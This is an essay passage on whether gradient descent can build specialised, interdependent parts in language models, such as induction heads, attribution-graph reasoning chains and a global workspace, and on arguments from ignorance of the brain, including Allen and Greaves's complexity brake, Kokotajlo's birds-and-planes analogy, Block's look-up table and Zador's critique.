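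Narrower tests give better evidence of specialisation. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), researchers disabled 5,228 neurons that they had identified as important for grammar, 1.1% of the model's 458,752. The predicted next word changed grammatical category, for instance from noun to verb, 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when they disabled the same number of random neurons. However, the neurons identified as important for grammar were scattered over many layers, and the result doesn't show that they are used only for grammar.

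Some units seem to be used for grammar in general. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares units' responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selects the 1% whose responses differ most. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, involved the same units.

How separate a function appears depends on how researchers look for it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models for neurons specialised for Chinese or English. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English neurons clearly hurt English more than Chinese in only five. Measuring a neuron's importance differently changed which language seemed to have its own neurons. Training evidently makes some units matter more than others for language, but these results are weak evidence for a language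 area with definite boundaries.

The resemblance to the brain is also partial. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) points out that the internal activity of language models can predict how the human language network responds to new sentences, but it doesn't claim that the models and the network match part for part.

### How an induction head works

Researchers understand one small mechanism, the induction head, much better. Induction heads help language models continue a pattern that has appeared only once, without any change to the models' weights. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that relies on another head in an earlier layer, often called a previous-token head.

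Suppose the text so far is "red 5 blue 8 red". The previous-token head adds a record to each token of what came before it:

| Position | Token | Record added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none |
| 2 | 5 | comes after "red" |
| 3 | blue | comes after "5" |
| 4 | 8 | comes after "blue" |
| 5 | red | comes after "8" |

The model then predicts the sixth token as follows:

1. The current token is "red", so the induction head looks for a record that says "comes after red".
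2. It finds one at position 2.
3. It copies the token at that position, "5", and makes it a more likely prediction.

If the next token is "5", the same procedure leads the model to predict "blue", so it can repeat a whole sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat". The heads help the model continue with "sat on the mat". Because the procedure matches tokens within the text, it also works for combinations that never appeared in the training data.

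*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of removing induction heads from three models that had to learn artificial sequences from their input text. Without these heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest, with 3 billion weights, did much worse than before but still better than chance, so it may have had other ways to do the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

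An induction head can't work without the previous-token head's records. Gradient descent regularly produces this pair, even though such a dependence might have stopped it from doing so. The records are probably of some use on their own, since the previous word helps to predict the next one.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how this happens in a simplified transformer trained on a simple task. They proved that, although the network has many weights, training can change them in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, three of these accounted for the appearance of the induction head. Training time grew with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the training time. The proof doesn't cover full-sized models, but it explains how small adjustments can build a mechanism with two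 interdependent parts.

Induction heads copy patterns, which is far simpler than reasoning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also argues that they play a major part in how large models learn from text more generally, but the evidence is mostly that the two abilities appear together.

### Tracing a chain of reasoning

In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two papers on tracing longer chains of causes. Its method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a particular prompt and the answer:

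1. Researchers train a simplified copy of the model from many small components called features. Only a few are active at a time, so each tends to have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas".
2. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. They remove weak connections and group features with similar meanings.
4. They check the diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

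Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", so the model didn't simply connect "Dallas" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have found a very similar two-step process in Llama 3.1 8B, a model made by a different company.

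*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses an example in which a model was given a prompt about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed that the symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. When researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the model's second diagnosis, a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder.

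Some of these mechanisms handle more than one kind of input. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison notes that Claude used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

The graphs only approximate the original model and leave a lot out. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that the method holds attention fixed, so a graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. People also interpreted the features by hand, which makes it easier to see a neat chain of reasoning where the real process is messier. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Changing the Texas features and getting the expected answer is better evidence than the graph alone, but it doesn't show how much of the model works this way.

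### A shared workspace

In a chain like the one from Dallas to Austin, one part of a network produces a result that another part uses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for a shared format for such results in Anthropic's Claude models. They took the idea from a theory that the human brain has many specialised processes and a small "global workspace" whose contents are available to all of them. The theory also tries to explain consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

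At each layer, a transformer has a list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to this list would affect what the model says, either immediately or later:

J = average of (change in the final layer's list ÷ change in this layer's list)

These are slopes like the ones backpropagation computes, but they describe the effect on later activity instead of on the error. The researchers averaged them over 1,000 texts to find what the model tends to do with a pattern of activity in general, rather than in one sentence. Multiplying a layer's list by J and applying the model's normal output step then ranks the words the model is ready to output. The researchers call the patterns found this way the J-space.

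One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts that needed a similar hidden step, such replacements produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

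Another experiment tested whether different parts of the model could use the same pattern. Swapping the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across a wider range of subjects, 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The swaps worked well for countries but badly for number words.

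The J-space was not involved in everything. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Say hello in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | writes Spanish | writes Spanish |
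| Notice an added French sentence | notices it | notices it |

Suppressing the J-space's most active patterns had a similarly selective effect. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model remained about as good at answering multiple-choice questions and judging whether a text was positive or negative. It also did much better on mathematical problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it could reread the intermediate results.

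The workspace seems to be small. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, and after the model read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six of them at once. Some attention heads specialise in relaying its contents from one token to another. When researchers planted a concept in the model's activity, the model could report it 54% of the time. Disabling the 1% of heads that did most of this relaying reduced the figure to 9%, whereas disabling random heads didn't reduce it.

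Gurnee and colleagues also found the workspace in a model that had not yet gone through post-training, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, emphasise that the original architecture had no division between a workspace and specialised modules, and that nothing in training explicitly encouraged one. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible thinking, but they have a stake in that conclusion, and it is based on only two kinds of system.

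The researchers were looking for a workspace and might have found one because of how they searched. In Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues point out that the method selects patterns by their effect on the model's output. It would therefore probably find influential patterns even if they belonged to several independent mechanisms, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing.

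Gurnee and colleagues partly answer this with one of their experiments. They identified hidden steps without using J, then divided each pattern into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping only the inside part changed the model's conclusion in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they also kept the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%. The J-space seems to matter for reasoning, but this doesn't prove that it is a single mechanism. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar research team at Google DeepMind, writes in the same commentary that he replicated the core claims on a different company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but was less convinced of the finer details.

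Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only name concepts that have a single token, and that it can find "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Some results make no sense to them, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace. They also have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate modules. Butlin and his colleagues think the rest of the model may have many circuits of varying sophistication, in which case the workspace would have no modules to coordinate.

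According to Dehaene and Naccache, the human workspace probably depends on dedicated neurons with long fibres, and signals circulating between brain areas keep its contents active. In Claude, the same units carry both the workspace and everything else, and signals pass through the layers in one direction for each token.

### What the designers supplied

Gradient descent formed these parts from general-purpose components that engineers supplied. These included attention heads, without which an induction head couldn't form, and the residual stream, which every layer can read and add to. The residual stream is already a kind of shared memory, so it's less surprising that a trained model uses part of it as a workspace. But before training, the heads in a layer differ only in their random starting weights. Training, rather than the engineers, made one head record previous tokens and one pattern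 stand for Texas.

Induction heads therefore refute the claim that specialised, interdependent parts must be designed by evolution or an engineer. Researchers know how these heads work, have tested what happens without them, and can partly explain how gradient descent produces them. The evidence about language units and the workspace is less certain, but the refutation doesn't depend on it.

This does not count against Yudkowsky's view that a mind needs many interdependent parts. If anything, the tracing experiments support that view, because networks that learned mainly by predicting text developed some parts of this kind.

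A defender of the complexity argument can still say that learning can't build every subsystem intelligence needs, but would have to identify one that no simple addition can supply either. Lasting memory may be the best candidate for a subsystem that learning can't build, because even better weights can't provide it if they stay fixed while people use the model. Engineers have to add a way to store notes or keep changing the weights, though either addition could be simple.

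## Whether ignorance of the brain shows that current AI is not intelligent

Researchers can explain an induction head much better than they can explain how a person learns a language. Some people cite this ignorance of the brain as a reason to deny that current AI is intelligent. They reason that if nobody knows how the brain produces intelligence, engineers can't have reproduced it.

### The complexity brake

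Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published a well-known argument of this kind, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, in October 2011. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for him. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected that by 2045 machines would reach the singularity, improving so fast that nobody could foresee what would follow.

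Their central premise, quoted in the argument map *Existential risk from AI*, is that nobody can write the necessary software "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they apply this to the brain, writing that evolution has shaped every structure in it "to do a particular thing" and that researchers find more variation the closer they look. Kling thinks cancer research and macroeconomics have the same problem.

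Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* connects the complexity brake with a calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He estimated how long it would take to work out all the interactions in a system, based on the number of ways to sort its parts into groups. Three parts can be sorted in 5 ways, and ten parts in 115,975. For the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex, his estimate was about 10 million years, even if the technology kept improving as fast as computer chips have. But the calculation counts every possible grouping, and a real neuron connects with only a tiny fraction of the others. And the time needed to understand a brain matters for AI only if Allen and Greaves's premise is true.

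AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lists the three routes to human-level software that Allen and Greaves considered: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that all three would probably take until after 2045. They thought that copying a brain would also require understanding it, because a scan wouldn't show how its parts behave, and that AI research was progressing slowly and had a complexity brake of its own. AI Impacts found too little support for these claims to judge them, because slow progress doesn't show that researchers will miss a particular date without a measure of both how fast they are progressing and how much work remains.

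Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, so theirs was a difficulty claim.

### Whether understanding has to come first

Kurzweil (2011) replied within a week or so in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title Allen had adapted. His main argument was that the genome is far too small for evolution to have designed every circuit individually. He thought that Allen and Greaves had focused on the details and missed the larger pattern. He said that a biologist modeling a pancreas has to understand one insulin-producing cell thoroughly and can then treat the rest as copies.

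The point about the genome is a good answer to the claim that evolution shaped every structure for a particular job. But Allen and Greaves also mentioned "environmental factors", so they could say that experience makes each circuit different. Much of the variation would then be learned content, which a simple rule might produce. The comparison with the pancreas is weaker, because insulin-producing cells all do nearly the same job, while a neuron's job depends on what it connects to.

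Kurzweil agreed that studying the brain would help AI researchers, but noted that they had already made much progress without it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, denied that anyone needs to understand the brain, because scanning would let people simulate systems they don't understand. This was too optimistic about scanning, because researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still can't reproduce most of what the worm does.

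Engineers instead built language models from scratch. To do that, they needed to know how to make a model, which is possible without knowing how it works. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics, the theory that explains them. Engineers can likewise train a neural network without knowing what its weights will come to represent.

By 2026 such training had produced systems that prove new theorems and work out unfamiliar games, even though there was still no deep science of cognition. So Allen and Greaves's premise is false for at least those abilities. It could still be true of the singularity, which they were writing about.

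Allen and Greaves were right about one weakness of the AI of their time. They said that children first acquire general knowledge and then add specialised knowledge, while AI researchers had mostly done the reverse, building narrow experts and hoping to combine them. Language models now learn in roughly the same order as children, with broad training on text followed by training in particular skills. But engineers didn't need a theory of how children learn to make this change.

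### Birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes the more general argument that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, will be hard to build. He imagines a debate between Shorty, who expects such AI soon after neural networks reach the size of the brain, and Longs, who doesn't. Each of Longs's objections resembles one that a sceptic about flying machines could have raised in the late 1800s.

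| Objection about AI | Objection about flight |
|---|---|
| The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation | Birds flap their wings, but the machines have propellers |
| Glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) or chemistry inside neurons might matter | The flow of air between feathers might matter |
| Nobody knows how brains learn from so little data | Nobody knows how birds soar without flapping |
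| Evolution needed billions of generations to produce humans | Evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds |

The objections about birds were reasonable, but aeroplanes flew anyway. Kokotajlo quotes an article about people who watched buzzards glide without flapping and guessed that the birds were drawing a mysterious lifting substance from the air. Few of them realised that air can rise. Engineers still have no complete theory of flapping flight.

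Kokotajlo then supposes that a very simple network ten times the size of the brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. He thinks that the human brain would look just as complicated in that world as it does in this one, for several reasons:

- Evolved things are usually hard for people to understand, even when a simple design could do a similar job.
- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, so natural selection would favour clever shortcuts in a smaller one.
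- Animals that spend longer learning have more chances to die before they reproduce, so some behaviour is better inherited.
- Evolution tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations in any case, so refinements come at little extra cost.
- An animal that is good at solving problems but has no interest in food or mating leaves no offspring. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore control what an animal wants, as the research on the hypothalamus and brainstem also suggests.

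As historical evidence, he and a research assistant collected figures on the power and weight of engines. They found that people achieved powered flight at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He infers that engines determined the decade in which people first flew, while insight and experiment determined who did it first.

This is a single invention, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence about AI. One of his examples was a crude aircraft that anyone could fly given a powerful enough engine, with a rotor on each side and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. He later acknowledged that a low centre of gravity wouldn't steady it. More power can make a design problem easier, but somebody still has to know how to keep the aircraft upright.

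### How far a complicated brain should change anyone's mind

Probability theory can show how much the argument depends on its assumptions. Let S be the claim that simple learning methods can produce intelligence, and let C be the observation that the human brain is complex. Bayes' rule gives the probability of S after taking C into account:

P(S given C) = P(C given S) × P(S) / [P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not-S) × P(not-S)]

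Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in S. If simple methods are not enough, an intelligent brain has to be complex, so P(C given not-S) is 1. Kokotajlo doesn't give numbers, but his reasons imply that a complex brain is very likely even if simple methods are enough. If that probability is 95%, the calculation is:

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.975 ≈ 0.49

Confidence in S falls only from 50% to 49%. The table shows the result for other assumptions.

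| Chance of a complex brain if simple methods are enough | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 49% | 79% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

People who disagree about how strongly the brain's complexity counts as evidence are in effect disagreeing about which row is right. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that evolution favours simple designs, which could be used to defend a lower row. But the more strongly evolution favours simplicity, the more surprising a complex brain would be if a simple one could have worked. Opponents of the complexity argument therefore can't rely fully on both that essay's reasoning and Kokotajlo's.

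Defenders of the complexity argument often list many features of the brain that AI lacks. These features aren't independent. If evolution tends to produce elaborate designs, that one tendency explains most of the list, and a twentieth feature adds almost nothing to the first. Suppose instead that 20 features were independent, and that each had a 95% chance of existing if simple methods are enough and was certain to exist if they aren't. The chance of all 20 existing if simple methods are enough would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and confidence that simple methods are enough would fall from 50% to 26%. Evidence that people can't solve new problems without one particular inherited mechanism would support the argument far more than a longer list.

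### Fusion power and the rarity of intelligence

Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that nuclear fusion supports the opposite conclusion. The Sun proves that fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, and physicists have long known that the key variables are the fuel's temperature, its density and how long it stays confined. In the 1950s someone like Shorty could have predicted that fusion power would arrive within a few years of reaching the right values. Around seventy years later there is still no commercial fusion power station. The Sun's gravity holds its fuel together, and engineers can't copy that, so they have to confine the fuel with magnets or lasers and make it several times hotter than the Sun's core. Evolution may also have had an advantage that engineers can't copy, such as the life experience of an immense number of animals.

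Others pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once. This suggests that intelligence is harder to produce than flight. It is hard to say how much harder, because any species intelligent enough to ask the question will find at least one example, its own, however unlikely intelligence was to evolve.

Both objections are good reasons to doubt Shorty's forecast, but they do little to change the 95% figure. The Sun isn't an evolved design, so fusion isn't evidence about whether evolution makes things more complicated than necessary. The rarity of human-level intelligence is a reason to start with less than 50% confidence in simple methods, but it doesn't make the brain's complexity stronger evidence.

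### What a sound argument would have to show

Kokotajlo thinks an argument from a feature of the brain can be sound, but it has to show both that the feature is probably necessary for transformative AI and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon after networks are large enough and train for long enough.

Kokotajlo's example is learning from little data. It would be a bad argument to say only that people learn from far less data than machines do, and that a person who learned as slowly as a machine would be severely disabled. This is because a bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would also be in trouble, yet aeroplanes work. The argument would be better with two more claims. The first is that running a company or designing new computer chips offers few examples to learn from, so a slow learner would always be out of date. The second is that making networks larger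 reduces the data they need, but not by enough to catch up with people. Kokotajlo thought this a good argument but wasn't persuaded, partly because he suspected some of its claims were false.

Later results are mixed. Progress on narrow tasks came quickly. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero needed the equivalent of two hours of play to learn a set of Atari video games about as well as people do. Language models came to solve a wide range of problems by learning from large amounts of data, although learning from little data may be necessary for jobs in which nobody can collect much.

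The claim that *current* AI isn't intelligent needs two slightly different premises. The feature must be necessary for intelligence, and current systems must lack both it and anything that does the same job. Ignorance of the brain supports neither premise. If nobody knows how a feature contributes to human intelligence, it is hard to argue that nothing else could replace it.

A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if someone has looked in a way that would probably have found evidence if the claim were true. Suppose half the people in a group have a disease, and a test detects 95% of cases and never gives a false alarm. Someone who tests negative has only about a 5% chance of having the disease (0.025 / 0.525), while someone who hasn't been tested still has a 50% chance. When a model repeatedly fails problems that any intelligent system should solve, that is like a negative test. Neuroscientists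 don't know which learning rules most synapses follow, but that is like having no test, because it would be equally true whether or not current AI was intelligent.

### Block's look-up table

Success at a test raises the opposite problem, because a system might give the right answers for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Ned Block made the classic case for this in 1981. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that could hold an hour-long typed conversation like this:

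1. A very large team of programmers lists every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
3. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

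Block writes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it never says anything foolish. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until one learns that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. His argument is a strong reason not to judge AI by its answers alone. It fits the definition of intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, because the machine's programmers have already dealt with anything a person could say to it.

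But psychologism supports the complexity argument much less than it might appear to, because Block excludes one kind of processing without requiring any particular other kind. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles as people do but whose minds work quite differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also argues that if people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would belong to the machine and not to its programmers, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents.

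Block says that his machine's processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence needs, though he admits he can't say exactly what this richness is. A defender of the complexity argument could identify it with the brain's elaborate design. But Block tentatively suggests that it involves applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, which a trained network might do.

### Whether language models are look-up tables

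No one could build Block's machine. He assumed, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only needed to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence.

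For real machines, the size matters a great deal. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) considers a table with a response to every possible 100-word conversation that uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The table would have 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, entries. The paper proposes a measure that, for a table with m entries of b bits each, is:

intelligence density = log₂ m / (m × b)

The top of the fraction is about 1,300 and the bottom is larger than 10⁴⁰⁰, so the table scores almost zero however good its answers are. The measure gives compact systems higher scores, and compactness isn't the same as intelligence, but it does show what is wrong with Block's machine. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up about 10¹³ bits, so it can't contain a separate answer for every conversation.

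*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a simpler illustration. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but anyone who knows how to multiply can work it out. If a system regularly answers questions that were not in its training data, it must be doing more than looking up answers.

A more realistic worry is that language models look up a large part of what they write. Block suggested that a smaller table might fool people if it also used tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA picked out key words such as "father" and turned "you" into "I", so if someone typed "You don't agree with me", it could ask why they thought that. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, recommend first assuming that a language model is like Block's machine, then looking for evidence that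 it isn't. They note that neural networks can memorise the labels of huge numbers of examples even when the labels are random and there is no pattern to learn.

Memorization inflates some scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers hid one answer option in questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Leading commercial models filled in the missing option far more often than they would have by chance, which suggests that they had seen the questions before.

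Memorization is a much poorer explanation for success at games the developers had never seen, or for a proof no person had found. The tracing experiments, in which changing an intermediate step such as "Texas" changed the answer, are also evidence against a look-up table. Millière and Buckner concluded in 2024 that language models are more than look-up tables, and the evidence for this has since grown stronger.

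### Brette's objection to programmable brains

Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, also thinks that mechanism matters, but he starts from the brain. *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* (Brette, 2026) argues that a brain isn't literally a computer because nobody can program it. To program a system is to change some of its parts at will to achieve a goal. Evolution doesn't program the brain, because it has no goals and it changes genes, which affect synapses only indirectly. Plasticity can't be programming either, because it follows its own rules, so a cat can't rewire itself to play chess.

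He also criticises an argument based on artificial neurons. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that networks of simple units can compute any logical operation. For example, suppose a unit with two inputs fires when the total strength of its active connections reaches 2. If each connection has a strength of 1, the unit fires only when both inputs are active, so it computes "and". If each has a strength of 2, one active input is enough, so it computes "or".

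Brette points out that this flexibility depends on someone outside the network choosing the strengths. In a brain, the strengths of synapses change as part of the same process as everything else, without a user adjusting them. A disorganised pile of transistors is not a computer, even though it could compute anything if someone wired it up correctly.

This is a good objection to the argument that the brain must be a computer because networks of simple units can compute anything. It also weakens any case for AI that assumes the brain is a computer. But it doesn't show that a computer can't be intelligent. Even if Brette is right about what brains are, a computer might solve the same problems in a different way, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

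His distinction also applies less neatly to trained networks than to ordinary programs. Engineers choose a language model's objective and training data, but gradient descent changes its weights according to a fixed rule, which is more like plasticity than like programming. The contrast with the brain is clearer after training, because the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, whereas synapses keep changing. People can debate whether this difference matters for intelligence without first explaining the whole brain.

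### "It only predicts words"

People often dismiss language models by saying that they only predict the next word or only do statistics. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which is concluding that a system can't have some more impressive ability because it can be described in simple, low-level terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only neurons firing.

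The low-level description may be accurate, but the critic also needs evidence that a system of that kind can't have the ability in question. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that engineers build language models to predict tokens but argues that this fact alone doesn't answer simple questions about what the models do. A model that solves an equation and a model that gets it wrong are both predicting the next token, so that description can't explain why only one of them succeeded.

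*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives critics a better argument than ignorance of the brain. The researchers gave networks a map with several paths leading away from a starting point and asked them to write out the path to a particular goal. The only difficult decision is which path to take first. During training, a network always sees the correct path so far, so it can predict nearly every later point by following the line from the previous one. It learns this shortcut but never learns how to choose the first step, so it chooses correctly no more often than by guessing.

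The same kind of network succeeded when it learned to write the path backwards from the goal, so the fault was in the training method rather than the architecture. This criticism covers a particular failure, its cause and a possible remedy, but it doesn't show that every model trained to predict words will plan badly, since developers now also reward models for reaching correct answers.

Pointing out the redescription fallacy exposes a mistake in reasoning, but it doesn't show that language models are intelligent. Millière and Buckner think such disputes depend at least partly on what trained models do and how they work inside, so general facts about an architecture or a training objective are often not enough to settle them.

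### Claims that AI works like the brain

Ignorance of the brain is at least as big a problem for people who say that AI works like the brain. Shorty begins by saying that human brains are giant neural networks, and that this is a reason to expect giant neural networks to be intelligent. But if nobody knows how the cortex assigns credit to its synapses, nobody can say that it learns the way an artificial network does.

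Comparisons of size have the same weakness. In Kokotajlo's imaginary debate, Shorty says that the largest network is only a thousandth the size of the brain. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, about a thousandth of the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex. This comparison treats one weight as equivalent to one synapse. If it took ten weights to do the work of a synapse, the model would be only a ten-thousandth of the size. If much of the brain's wiring has nothing to do with intelligence, the gap would be smaller than it looks. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" vague, so his argument doesn't depend on any particular conversion, but a forecast of when networks will match the brain does.

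Showing that two systems differ takes less knowledge than showing that they are alike. A few facts, such as a language model's fixed weights and the separate backward pass in its training, are enough to show that it isn't a copy of a brain. To show that the two learn in the same way, researchers would have to know the brain's learning rules. We can therefore be fairly confident that language models and brains work differently in important ways. Whether the models are intelligent is a separate question, as it was with Block's Martians.

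### Zador's four-year-old

Claims about what AI can't do also go out of date. In 2019 Zador wrote that in language, reasoning and common sense, artificial networks "cannot approach the cognitive capabilities of a four-year old". He added that nobody could make a machine that could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher, and doubted that scaling up the methods of the time would be enough.

This was a reasonable description of AI in 2019, but much of it is no longer true. Language models now write working programs and prove theorems, which no four-year-old can do. Common sense is harder to compare, because so much of a child's involves handling objects and dealing with people in person. Loading a dishwasher is no longer completely out of reach for AI. In 2025 the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot doing it, though a company's video doesn't show how often the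 robot fails. Zador's doubt about scaling is hard to test directly, because developers have changed their training methods as well as making their models bigger.

Zador made a more lasting argument in reply to the comparison with flight. An aeroplane is faster than a bird and can carry far more, but it can't dive into the water to catch a fish or swoop silently from a tree onto a mouse. He thinks that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match it. Unlike an appeal to mystery, this is a claim that something is necessary, which is the first of Kokotajlo's two conditions.

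Zador's argument has some force if a machine must match people at everything to count as intelligent, and the uneven abilities of current AI are roughly what he would expect. But if intelligence means solving a wide range of problems, including new ones, a machine can be intelligent while being much better than people at some things and worse at others. Zador listed language and reasoning among the abilities that networks lacked, and engineers have since made great progress on both without copying the brain's structure. His argument now rests mainly on physical skills and lifelong learning. A robot that learned by gradient descent to do what a four-year-old can do in an unfamiliar kitchen would be strong evidence that even these don't require a brain-like design.
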